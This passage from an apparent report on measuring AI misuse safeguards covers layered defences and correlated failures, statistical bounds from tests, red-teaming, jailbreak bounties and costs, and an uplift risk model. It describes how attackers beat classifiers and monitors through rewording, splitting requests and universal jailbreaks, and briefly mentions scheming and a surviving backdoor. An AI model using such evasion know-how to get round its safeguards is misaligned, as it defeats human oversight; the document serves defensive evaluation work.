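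The last objection is that people may stop testing once they have a default, as some users of layer of protection analysis do. If every input classifier is credited with 90% effectiveness, a company that only wants the credit has no reason to build a good one. A good result for one method could also be applied to others without evidence that they work as well. Feakins and colleagues describe work in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research used a particular kind of training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they read it as an implicit argument about risk reduction. Someone could easily enter "tenfold" under "alignment training" in a table of defaults, and another developer could then claim that figure for different training on a different model.

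Together, these are strong reasons not to give AI safeguards a generous default value for effectiveness. They are weaker reasons against a low limit on the effectiveness developers may claim, because setting a limit does not require knowing how well the typical safeguard works.

### What exists instead of a table

A search of research preprints found no published table of default effectiveness values for frontier AI mitigations, although one could exist in a standard or a company document. Some work ranks mitigations without giving them values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from a hierarchy in general product safety, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It orders AI mitigations similarly, from training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider ecosystem. Such a ranking helps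 a developer decide what to try first, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

Expert opinion is another substitute. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

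| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

These percentages are the shares of experts who agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, not estimates of how much it would reduce it. An expert who agrees that filtering would reduce a risk may have in mind a reduction of 10% or of 99%. The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. A safety case has to establish that a measure works well in practice, and it cannot use the survey as evidence of this. Only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, where most of the people who operate these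 safeguards work.

Most of the measures the experts favoured would not fit into a residual-risk formula. Of the eight that Uuk and colleagues single out as priorities, only filtering acts directly on an attempt at misuse. The others, such as audits, whistleblower protection and board risk committees, make it more likely that a company will have good safeguards and notice when they fail. The survey is a reasonable record of which measures experts thought worth adopting in 2024, before most of the models and attacks that a current safety case must address had appeared.

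The nearest thing to a working table of defaults is BenchRisk, though it serves a different purpose. It rates how far people can rely on AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the scheme, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 mitigations. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Experts then assign each mitigation a fraction by which it reduces the likelihood, the severity or both.

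One such failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and so tune their models to it. If the benchmark's owner restricts how often developers can run it, the scheme cuts the likelihood by 70%, from 1 to 0.3, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. The effects of further mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

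BenchRisk has some of the advantages claimed for default values. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks on one scale, mostly from public documents, and anyone can propose a change to a value. It also has the weaknesses that critics of defaults would expect. When five co-authors separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations, even though they were judging only whether each mitigation was in place, which is surely easier than judging how much it helps. The formula does not account for overlap between mitigations. Benchmark operators also do not have to prove that they have done what they say. This may be tolerable for rating benchmarks, but in a safety case for a dangerous model, the same rule would let a developer get credit for a safeguard by stating that it exists.

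### A low limit that evidence can raise

A regulator could instead set a low default value and require developers to justify anything higher. The older industries do this for ordinary control systems and for nuclear software. For AI, the values would have to come from judgement. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' forecasts, and a regulator could use it to choose the values.

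In a hypothetical scheme, a regulator lets a developer assume that a recognised type of safeguard cuts expected harm by 50% if it is installed but barely tested. The developer can assume up to 90% once outside attackers, free to adapt their methods, have tried to beat the current version, and more than that only with evidence about the whole system. In the earlier example, expected harm without safeguards was $20 million a year and the maximum tolerable was $1 million. One safeguard at 50% leaves $10 million, and three leave $2.5 million if their effects are multiplied. Both results are over the limit, so the developer can use the default for planning but has to do the testing before release.

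Even a 50% default may be too high. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference to the success of the strongest attack. A low default is conservative only if nearly every safeguard in the class exceeds it, and some safeguards do nothing against determined attackers. For deliberate misuse, a cap is therefore easier to defend than a default. The developer would start with no credit and earn it through testing, up to the cap. A small default might still be reasonable for careless or curious users, who are not looking for gaps in the safeguards.

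A cap can also make a safety objective harder to meet. The fatality objective in the earlier example required safeguards to stop 99.9999% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If each safeguard were capped at 90%, a developer would need six fully independent safeguards, and it is hard to think of that many. The developer would have to reduce the number of attempts instead, for instance by giving access only to vetted users. The cap would sometimes hold back a model whose safeguards were good enough, and a regulator would have to accept that.

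### The arithmetic of layers

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI, for example, describes its protections as layered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual way to estimate their combined effect is to multiply together the share of attacks that each layer misses. If the layers fail independently, the product is the share that gets past all of them.

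Layers are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three at once. That cause operates in 1% of attacks. Each layer also has failures of its own in a further 9%, which we can still treat as independent. The share that gets through is about

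*0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.011*

This is roughly ten times worse than before, although each layer still misses 10% when tested alone. Nearly all of the total comes from the shared cause. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Share of attacks that pass all three layers | Expected harm per year in the earlier example |
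|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 0.002 | $39,000 |
| 10% | 0.011 | $215,000 |
| 50% | 0.050 | $1.0 million |
| All | 0.100 | $2.0 million |

The developer in the example stays within the tolerable $1 million as long as less than about half of the failures are shared. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the true share is plausibly below half, which is easier than estimating it exactly. With a stricter limit of $100,000, the developer would have to show that the share was below about 4%.

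Adding layers helps less when they tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten, the same as a single technique, if they always fail together. If a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten, they all fail together about one time in a hundred, which is barely better than three techniques with the same overlap would do.

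In the three-layer example, reducing the shared cause of failure also helps more than improving the individual layers. Halving each layer's own failures from 9% to 4.5% lowers the total from about 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving the shared cause from 1% to 0.5% lowers it to about 0.57%. A team that tests and improves each safeguard separately could therefore do a lot of work and barely reduce the total.

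### What AI safeguards have in common

A developer may build a classifier or monitor from the same base model as the assistant it checks, and Dung and Mai note that researchers have trained models on feedback from an AI evaluator that started from the same model. If the base model does not detect that a request is dangerous, the assistant may answer it and the classifier may let the answer through.

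Layers can also share training data. If the developer trains both the refusals and the classifier on the same collection of harmful requests, a type of request missing from that collection may get past both. A single attack can also work on several layers for a reason unrelated to how they were built. The Frontier Model Forum mentions attackers who rephrase a harmful request, break it into steps or put it in a different context. Filters that look at one message at a time will struggle with a request spread over many innocent-looking messages, however many such filters there are.

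Yang's study gives the clearest measurement of how much it matters when filters miss the same actions. It used 560 actions that a filter should have blocked. Two of the filters were language models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1%. Both missed 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other did too about half the time. Pairing a judge with the rule-based filter, which uses no model, worked much better. The rule-based filter missed 13.4% by itself, but it and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

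In Yang's results, all six possible pairs of the four judges tended to fail together, although three judges belonged to Anthropic's Claude family and the fourth was recorded as GPT-5.5. The results therefore do not support blaming a shared base model, and buying the second filter from another company does not guarantee that it will fail independently of the first.

This is probably partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one attack in ten is cunning, and each of three layers misses 55% of cunning attacks and 5% of ordinary ones. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers share no model, data or design, together they miss about 1.7% of attacks, 17 times the 0.1% that multiplying their miss rates would give, because cunning attacks are more likely to get past every layer. If attackers learned from one another until every attack was cunning, the three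 layers together would miss about 17%.

The share of joint failure that comes from difficulty is hard to establish. Yang estimated it at 32% to 62% for the judges, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the harmful request explained 71% of the association between safeguards on their main model, excluding the strong classifier, and 34% on a model that refuses more readily. They also ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards, and the two runs succeeded on much the same requests. No two safeguards failed together detectably more than these runs succeeded together, even two that the researchers had trained on the same data. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguards were not independent, but not that a shared model or shared data was the reason.

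The developer's multiplication is wrong either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the cause is a shared base model, a different model should help. If the cause is that some attacks are hard to recognise, a different model may do little, and the developer needs a layer that does not depend on recognising them, such as a limit on who has access.

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for making AI systems behave safely. They compare seven techniques against seven general ways a technique might fail, such as companies being unwilling to pay for safety or AI capabilities jumping suddenly. They tentatively conclude, from theory alone, that the techniques share many ways of failing. They also cite an experiment in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

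### How much credit a stack should get

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to attack all the safeguards together. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with six of their seven safeguards, leaving out the strong classifier because it hid the effect of the others. They first attacked each safeguard separately and found that 47% of harmful requests got past every one, which suggested that 47% would also get past the six combined. This method already allows for requests that are hard for every layer to stop. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. The best of the six alone had let through 65%, so the other five helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests suggested.

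Multiplying the six individual success rates would have given about 14%. But about a quarter of the attacks failed even with no safeguards, and that calculation also makes the mistake of counting those failures six times. Each layer's figure should measure how much the layer reduces the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Adding a layer can also bring almost no benefit. In four tests of paired safeguards, no pair did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards, 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for the strong classifier alone, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. The full set also refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests, more than the 60% expected from testing the safeguards separately. A company might well loosen its filters to reduce these false refusals, and the old effectiveness figure would then no longer apply.

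A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by all three were caught by the rule-based filter and how many by a fourth judge. Counting a referral to a human as a miss, the filter caught 86 across the four sets and the fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the filter's own miss rate by a fifth but caught no more of the actions the judges had missed. The crude list of 50 patterns, useless as a sole defence, caught nine. Dung and Mai argue on similar grounds that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances.

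However, Yang's result for the rule-based filter is probably the best case. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the judge to catch it. The study found near-perfect independence between the filter and the judge on a fixed set of cases, none of which was designed to get past both.

A sensible rule for safety cases would be to credit a stack only with what it achieves when people attack the whole stack in the version the developer will release. The Frontier Model Forum says developers already test safeguards both individually and in combination, so this rule would mostly change which result goes into the risk calculation. Until the combined result is available, the stack should get no more credit than its best layer gets on its own. This limit is close to what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for their pairs.

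## What evidence an effectiveness figure needs

When testers attack a complete set of safeguards, they usually report a count, such as no harmful answers in 500 attempts. To use that count in a safety case, the developer has to work out how high the true failure rate could still be, and ask whether the testers looked for weaknesses as hard as a real attacker would.

### What a clean test can show

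Suppose that a safeguard fails in a share *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

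*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By this calculation, the relief valve that passed all 15 yearly tests could have had a true failure rate as high as 3 ÷ 15, or one in five.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Supporting a claim that a safeguard fails less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the safeguard fails once, it takes about 4,700 trials, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. Strictly speaking, a developer who fixes the flaw after a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

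The last row of the table corresponds to the 99.9999% effectiveness that the fatality objective required in the earlier example. If an attempt is a project of at least two weeks, as Clymer and colleagues define it, three million clean attempts would take more than 100,000 years of work, so nobody can support the 99.9999% figure by sampling.

Testers can also overcount their trials. A set of 3,000 prompts might consist of 30 harmful requests, each reworded 100 times. If the rewordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the set contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%.

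### Why effort is a better measure against attackers

Even with independent trials, the bound only applies to inputs like the ones in the test. This is fine for a relief valve, because pressure surges are no more likely when the valve is stuck. But people who want to misuse a model search for inputs on which the mitigation fails, and they can reuse any they find.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a harmful request past a classifier. A tester who tries 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for random wordings. But an attacker can keep trying until a wording works and then reuse it, so that the classifier fails against this attacker nearly every time from then on.

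A more useful measure is how much an attacker would have to spend to find a wording that gets past the classifier. If one wording in ten thousand works and each try costs one cent, an attacker who guesses at random would spend about $100 on average. If only one in ten million works, the average is about $100,000. A test of 3,000 random prompts would probably give both classifiers a perfect score, although the second takes a thousand times as many tries to beat. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they need fewer tries. A tester therefore has to measure the effort by having skilled people or programs carry out the search.

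Effort is measured in hours, dollars or number of tries, so it must be converted to a percentage before it can be used in the residual-risk formula. Clymer and colleagues do this by estimating how much time potential attackers would be willing to spend.

### The steps of a safeguard evaluation

In February 2025 AISI published a procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

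1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. The developer describes the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from reaching the system at all, and some maintain the other safeguards over time.
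3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and third parties either collect some of it or assess what the developer has collected.
4. The developer plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI recommends showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

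The first step is easy to skip, but the others depend on it. "Our classifier blocks 99% of harmful prompts" could be excellent evidence for a requirement about curious teenagers but almost useless for one about a determined group that can spend a month trying to get past the classifier.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the methods developers use for the third step. Internal teams know how the model works but may share the company's blind spots. Specialist firms bring experience from testing other companies' models, and selected academics can study a narrow question for longer. Bounties pay anyone who finds a vulnerability, and in other exercises one team attacks while another tries to detect the attack. The Forum also says many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, such as higher limits on requests. This makes the result conservative,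 provided the testers are also as skilled and persistent as the attackers.

### Block rates on fixed test sets

The easiest evidence to collect is the share of harmful prompts on a fixed list that a safeguard blocks. A developer can run the same list on every new version within hours, compare the results, and notice if an update has broken something. Block rates are also reasonable evidence of how well the safeguard stops people who ask a harmful question once and give up when the model refuses.

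These figures provide little evidence about more determined attackers, and they may not be comparable between companies. VentureBeat contrasted the system cards (the documents developers publish about a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's figures came from automated campaigns of 200 attempts, in which the attacking program learned as it went, whereas OpenAI reported resistance to jailbreak attempts. A success rate for one attempt is hard to compare with a rate for 200, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up.

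A bad result on a fixed test set is more informative than a good one. If a safeguard misses many prompts that were not written to evade it, it will not stop people who are trying to evade it.

### Expert red-teaming

In partnership with leading AI companies, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to defeat the companies' safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Every system would therefore fail a pass-or-fail test, but the time AISI needed to break them varied widely.

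The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that AISI attacked with requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, so the systems would have had similar block rates if tested only with the finished attacks, even though one took about 40 times as long to defeat.

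The time to defeat also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes the difference mostly to how much work companies put into particular defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, or use the figure for biological misuse in a safety case about cyberattacks.

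These times support a claim about how much effort skilled people need, which a safety case about misuse requires. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, so an expert's time is a conservative estimate for novices. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers can be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

The main weakness is the small number of measurements. If finding a jailbreak is like waiting for a random event, a single search that took 7 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to about 136 hours. A cautious analyst would assume 2 hours or run more searches. Hours of human work can also become a misleading unit if attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

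The conditions of the test affect the time too. If a company bans its red team's accounts, the testers spend time opening new ones and find fewer vulnerabilities. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when the system would have banned them, and adding a time penalty for each would-be ban. A separate team would work out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

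### Bounties

A bounty program reaches more people than a red team can employ. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one that tests the classifiers protecting its more capable models against chemical and biological misuse. Approved participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the protected model. They try to make it give informative answers to eight harmful biological questions, and an automated grader judges the answers. The company pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for partial ones. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part.

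This is better evidence than most, because the participants can adapt their methods and have a good reason to keep trying. They have found jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it has fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. In its limited tests, most of the jailbreaks made the model's answers worse.

The number of participants does not measure their effort. One hundred people who each spend an evening on the problem are much weaker evidence than ten who each spend a month. With only eight questions, someone could also find a method that works on those eight and little else, or miss one that would work on a ninth. People who would rather sell a jailbreak than report it may never enter. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme would lose its value if universal jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty, and pays contractors to look for such jailbreaks on black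 markets.

SecurityWeek reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for a later model, Claude Fable 5, in an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours. A version of the 3/n bound applies here too. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of searching, 1,000 hours without one is compatible with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours. Forty people of similar skill could put in 330 hours in about one working day. The real rate may well be far lower, and even 330 hours compares well with the 7 hours in AISI's report. In the system card, Anthropic calls the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. That seems about right on this evidence, but the bounty alone cannot show that an organised group would fail.

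### Outside testing under equal conditions

Developers choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models under the same conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one.

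| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The low figures are the most convincing part of the study, because finding a working attack for $58 shows that the safeguards are weak, whatever the study left out. The high figures apply only to attacks that the toolkit can build. FAR.AI held back some known attacks and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

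AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true, since a different attacker may use a different method. But a developer who had cited the FAR.AI test as proof that no universal jailbreak existed would have been wrong.

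Even $14,000 might not be enough for some safety cases. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so a novice with more than $14,000 could afford the search. To rule out all novices on cost alone, a developer would need to keep testing until the search had cost at least $30,000.

Outside testers often get limited access and little time. With only public access, they can tell whether the whole system fails, but usually not which safeguard failed or how close the others came to stopping the attack.

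### What counts as a defeat

These studies define success differently. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, and AISI looks for answers about as accurate as an unprotected model's. Clymer and colleagues would grade each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). An attack that worked on 70% of requests would fall below FAR.AI's threshold, although it might give someone most of what they needed.

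The right threshold depends on the harm. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and leave the model's abilities intact. But it admits that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. In that case, a narrow jailbreak that testers had graded as minor could be enough.

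In an early draft of a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

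In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A list of defeated safeguards that omits what attackers gained is therefore hard to use in a risk estimate.

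### Data from live use

After release, a developer can see how real people try to misuse the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. These cases show that the company catches some misuse, but not what share it catches, because nobody has counted the operations it missed.

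A second detector can help estimate that number. Suppose the real-time classifiers flag 40 harmful conversations, and a slower monitor working separately flags 30, including 20 that the classifiers also flagged. The classifiers caught 20 of the monitor's 30, or about 67%, which suggests that their 40 were about 67% of a total of 60. The true total is probably higher, because two detectors tend to miss the same cases. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report said the company was using slower monitoring of this kind, which might help measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February 2026 the company had made it a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough".

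Anthropic also used outside information to check a prediction. In 2025 it expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of none available in at least the previous six months. The prediction is a good example of a figure that later events could have contradicted. However, it covers only public jailbreaks, and Anthropic admits that it may have found none in private forums because it was looking in the wrong places.

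Live data can also show whether a safeguard is running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The contractors were presumably not trying to build weapons, so there may have been no harm, but no test of the classifiers could have revealed the gap. If a classifier stops 99% of the attempts it screens but screens only 95% of all attempts, it stops about 94% overall. About 6% then get through, rather than the 1% expected from testing the classifier.

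Anthropic deliberately leaves some gaps by letting vetted customers use its models without these classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. It sends identical test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that all three block the same content. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers assess safeguards for each major way of offering a model, instead of publishing one result per model.

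### Grading the evidence

GovAI's authors say that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. For a claim about determined attackers, a reviewer could grade the evidence roughly like this:

| Grade | Evidence | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A description of the safeguard | Nothing |
| 1 | Block rates on a fixed test set | Some protection against casual misuse |
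| 2 | Attacks by the developer's own staff, who can adapt their methods | A provisional estimate of the effort to defeat the safeguard |
| 3 | Attacks by skilled outsiders on the whole system, with hours, pay, access and definition of success all stated | An estimate of the effort for attackers of similar skill |
| 4 | Grade 3, plus live data on coverage and misuse | The same estimate for the system as people actually use it |

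The grade describes the quality of the evidence, so excellent evidence that a safeguard is weak still earns a high grade, as with the $58 figure for Grok 4.5. A developer should not be able to make up for a low grade by running more tests, because another million prompts from a fixed test set would still provide no evidence of how the safeguard performs against an attacker who writes a new prompt.

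On this scale, Anthropic's evidence on biological misuse comes close to grade 4, since it combines a long-running bounty, outside red-teaming and checks on live use. It falls short because the company has redacted some details and the published account omits how many hours the participants spent. FAR.AI's test is nearer to grade 3, though its toolkit covers only part of what a skilled attacker might try.

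### The cost of false positives

An effectiveness figure needs to come with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A classifier that blocked every request would be 100% effective at stopping misuse but useless. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems tuned to catch more misuse often refuse more harmless requests and can slow the service down.

Harmful requests are rare, which makes the trade-off worse. If 10 conversations in a million are attempts at serious misuse, a classifier that catches 99% of them but also blocks 1% of harmless conversations would stop about 10 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1. Reducing that ratio to 10 to 1 would require a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and a looser classifier would probably miss more attacks.

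Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions did not trigger a fallback from the model's full capabilities, but averages like this can hide a heavy burden on particular users. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered at a rate of 42% on the FrontierBench benchmark with Fable 5 and 5% with the later Opus 5, with little change in measured resistance to attack. If that holds up, better design can sometimes reduce false positives with little loss of protection.

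Developers can also reduce false positives by deciding that some requests are no longer harmful enough to block. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. A test set written for Fable 5 might count answers to those requests as failures, even though Anthropic intends Fable 5.1 to give them. Anyone comparing the two models' block rates would first have to remove those requests from the test.

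## Turning red-team results into a risk estimate

Red teams measure how much effort it takes to beat a set of safeguards. To judge whether the safeguards are enough, a developer also has to estimate how many people would make that effort and what harm they would do. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which measurements developers should take and what results would correspond to an acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues published one answer in May 2025, an example safety case for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant. AISI presents it as one of several possible approaches.

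### The evasion-cost curve

The developer first has specialists in the threat write harmful requests for each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The specialists keep these requests from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that its safeguards treat both alike.

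Each red-team member tries to get as many requests answered as possible. Testers may reword a request, break it into parts, piece an answer together from several conversations, and start with whichever requests look easiest. Letting them choose the order makes the result more conservative, because a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

Each tester's result is a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Suppose two testers each get 20 requests answered in 80 hours. The first handles the requests one at a time, spending 4 hours on each. The second spends 76 hours finding a universal jailbreak and gets all 20 answers in the last 4 hours. An attacker who needs 5 answers could get them in 20 hours by handling requests one at a time, but would take 77 hours with the universal jailbreak. An attacker who needs 100 answers would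 take 400 hours one at a time, but 96 hours with the universal jailbreak. The 80-hour total alone would not show this difference.

The developer also has to decide how much to tell testers about the right answers. The most realistic option is to tell them nothing and penalise each wrong answer they submit, since a novice who follows bad instructions loses time. The example case lets testers submit an answer every five minutes without a penalty. The most conservative option is to give testers the answers in advance, so that they can tell when the model is wrong. This also accounts for testers in a long-running programme who have seen the requests before.

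The developer tests account bans separately and adds the time needed to replace banned accounts to each tester's time. If the system would have banned a tester four times, and a replacement account takes five hours to set up, the developer adds 20 hours to that tester's time.

The test also has to adjust the timing of patches. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it for every request before the next update. In the test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

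Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone has tested. This extrapolation is difficult, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing.

Red-team exercises already collect some of this information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's answer, and testers reported how long they had spent developing each jailbreak. But to plot an evasion-cost curve, a developer would need to know when each request first succeeded, and self-reported total times are a weak substitute.

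### The uplift model

The curve shows how long the safeguards delay an attacker. The uplift model converts that delay into a change in expected harm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of misuse attempts per year | Threat specialists |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat specialists |
| *f(t)* | Distribution of the time people invest in an attempt | Threat specialists |
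| *p₀(t)* | Probability of success after time *t* with no assistant | Threat specialists |
| *p₁(t)* | Probability of success after time *t* with the unprotected assistant | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
| *E(r)* | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team |
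| *p₂(t)* | Probability of success after time *t* with the safeguarded assistant | The model |

The red team supplies only one of the seven inputs. In each situation, the annual risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average probability of success:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The integral averages over attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. Putting *p₀* in the formula gives *R₀*, the risk without the assistant, and putting in *p₂* gives *R₂*, the risk with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is *R₂ − R₀*.

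The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses *p₁*, the curve for the unprotected assistant. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for no assistant, and the formula would otherwise subtract the wrong risk.

The safeguards enter the model by shifting the success curve:

*p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)*

With the unprotected assistant, a novice completes *r* requests in time *r/Q*. With safeguards, the same requests take *E(r)* longer, after which the novice is just as likely to succeed. Suppose a novice needs one month to ask 30 questions and use the answers, and another month to get those questions past the safeguards. After two months, the novice is as likely to succeed as they would have been after one month with the unprotected assistant.

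The formula also covers measures outside the AI system. For example, a government that hardened its power grid against cyberattacks could lower the probability of success or the damage per success.

### A worked example

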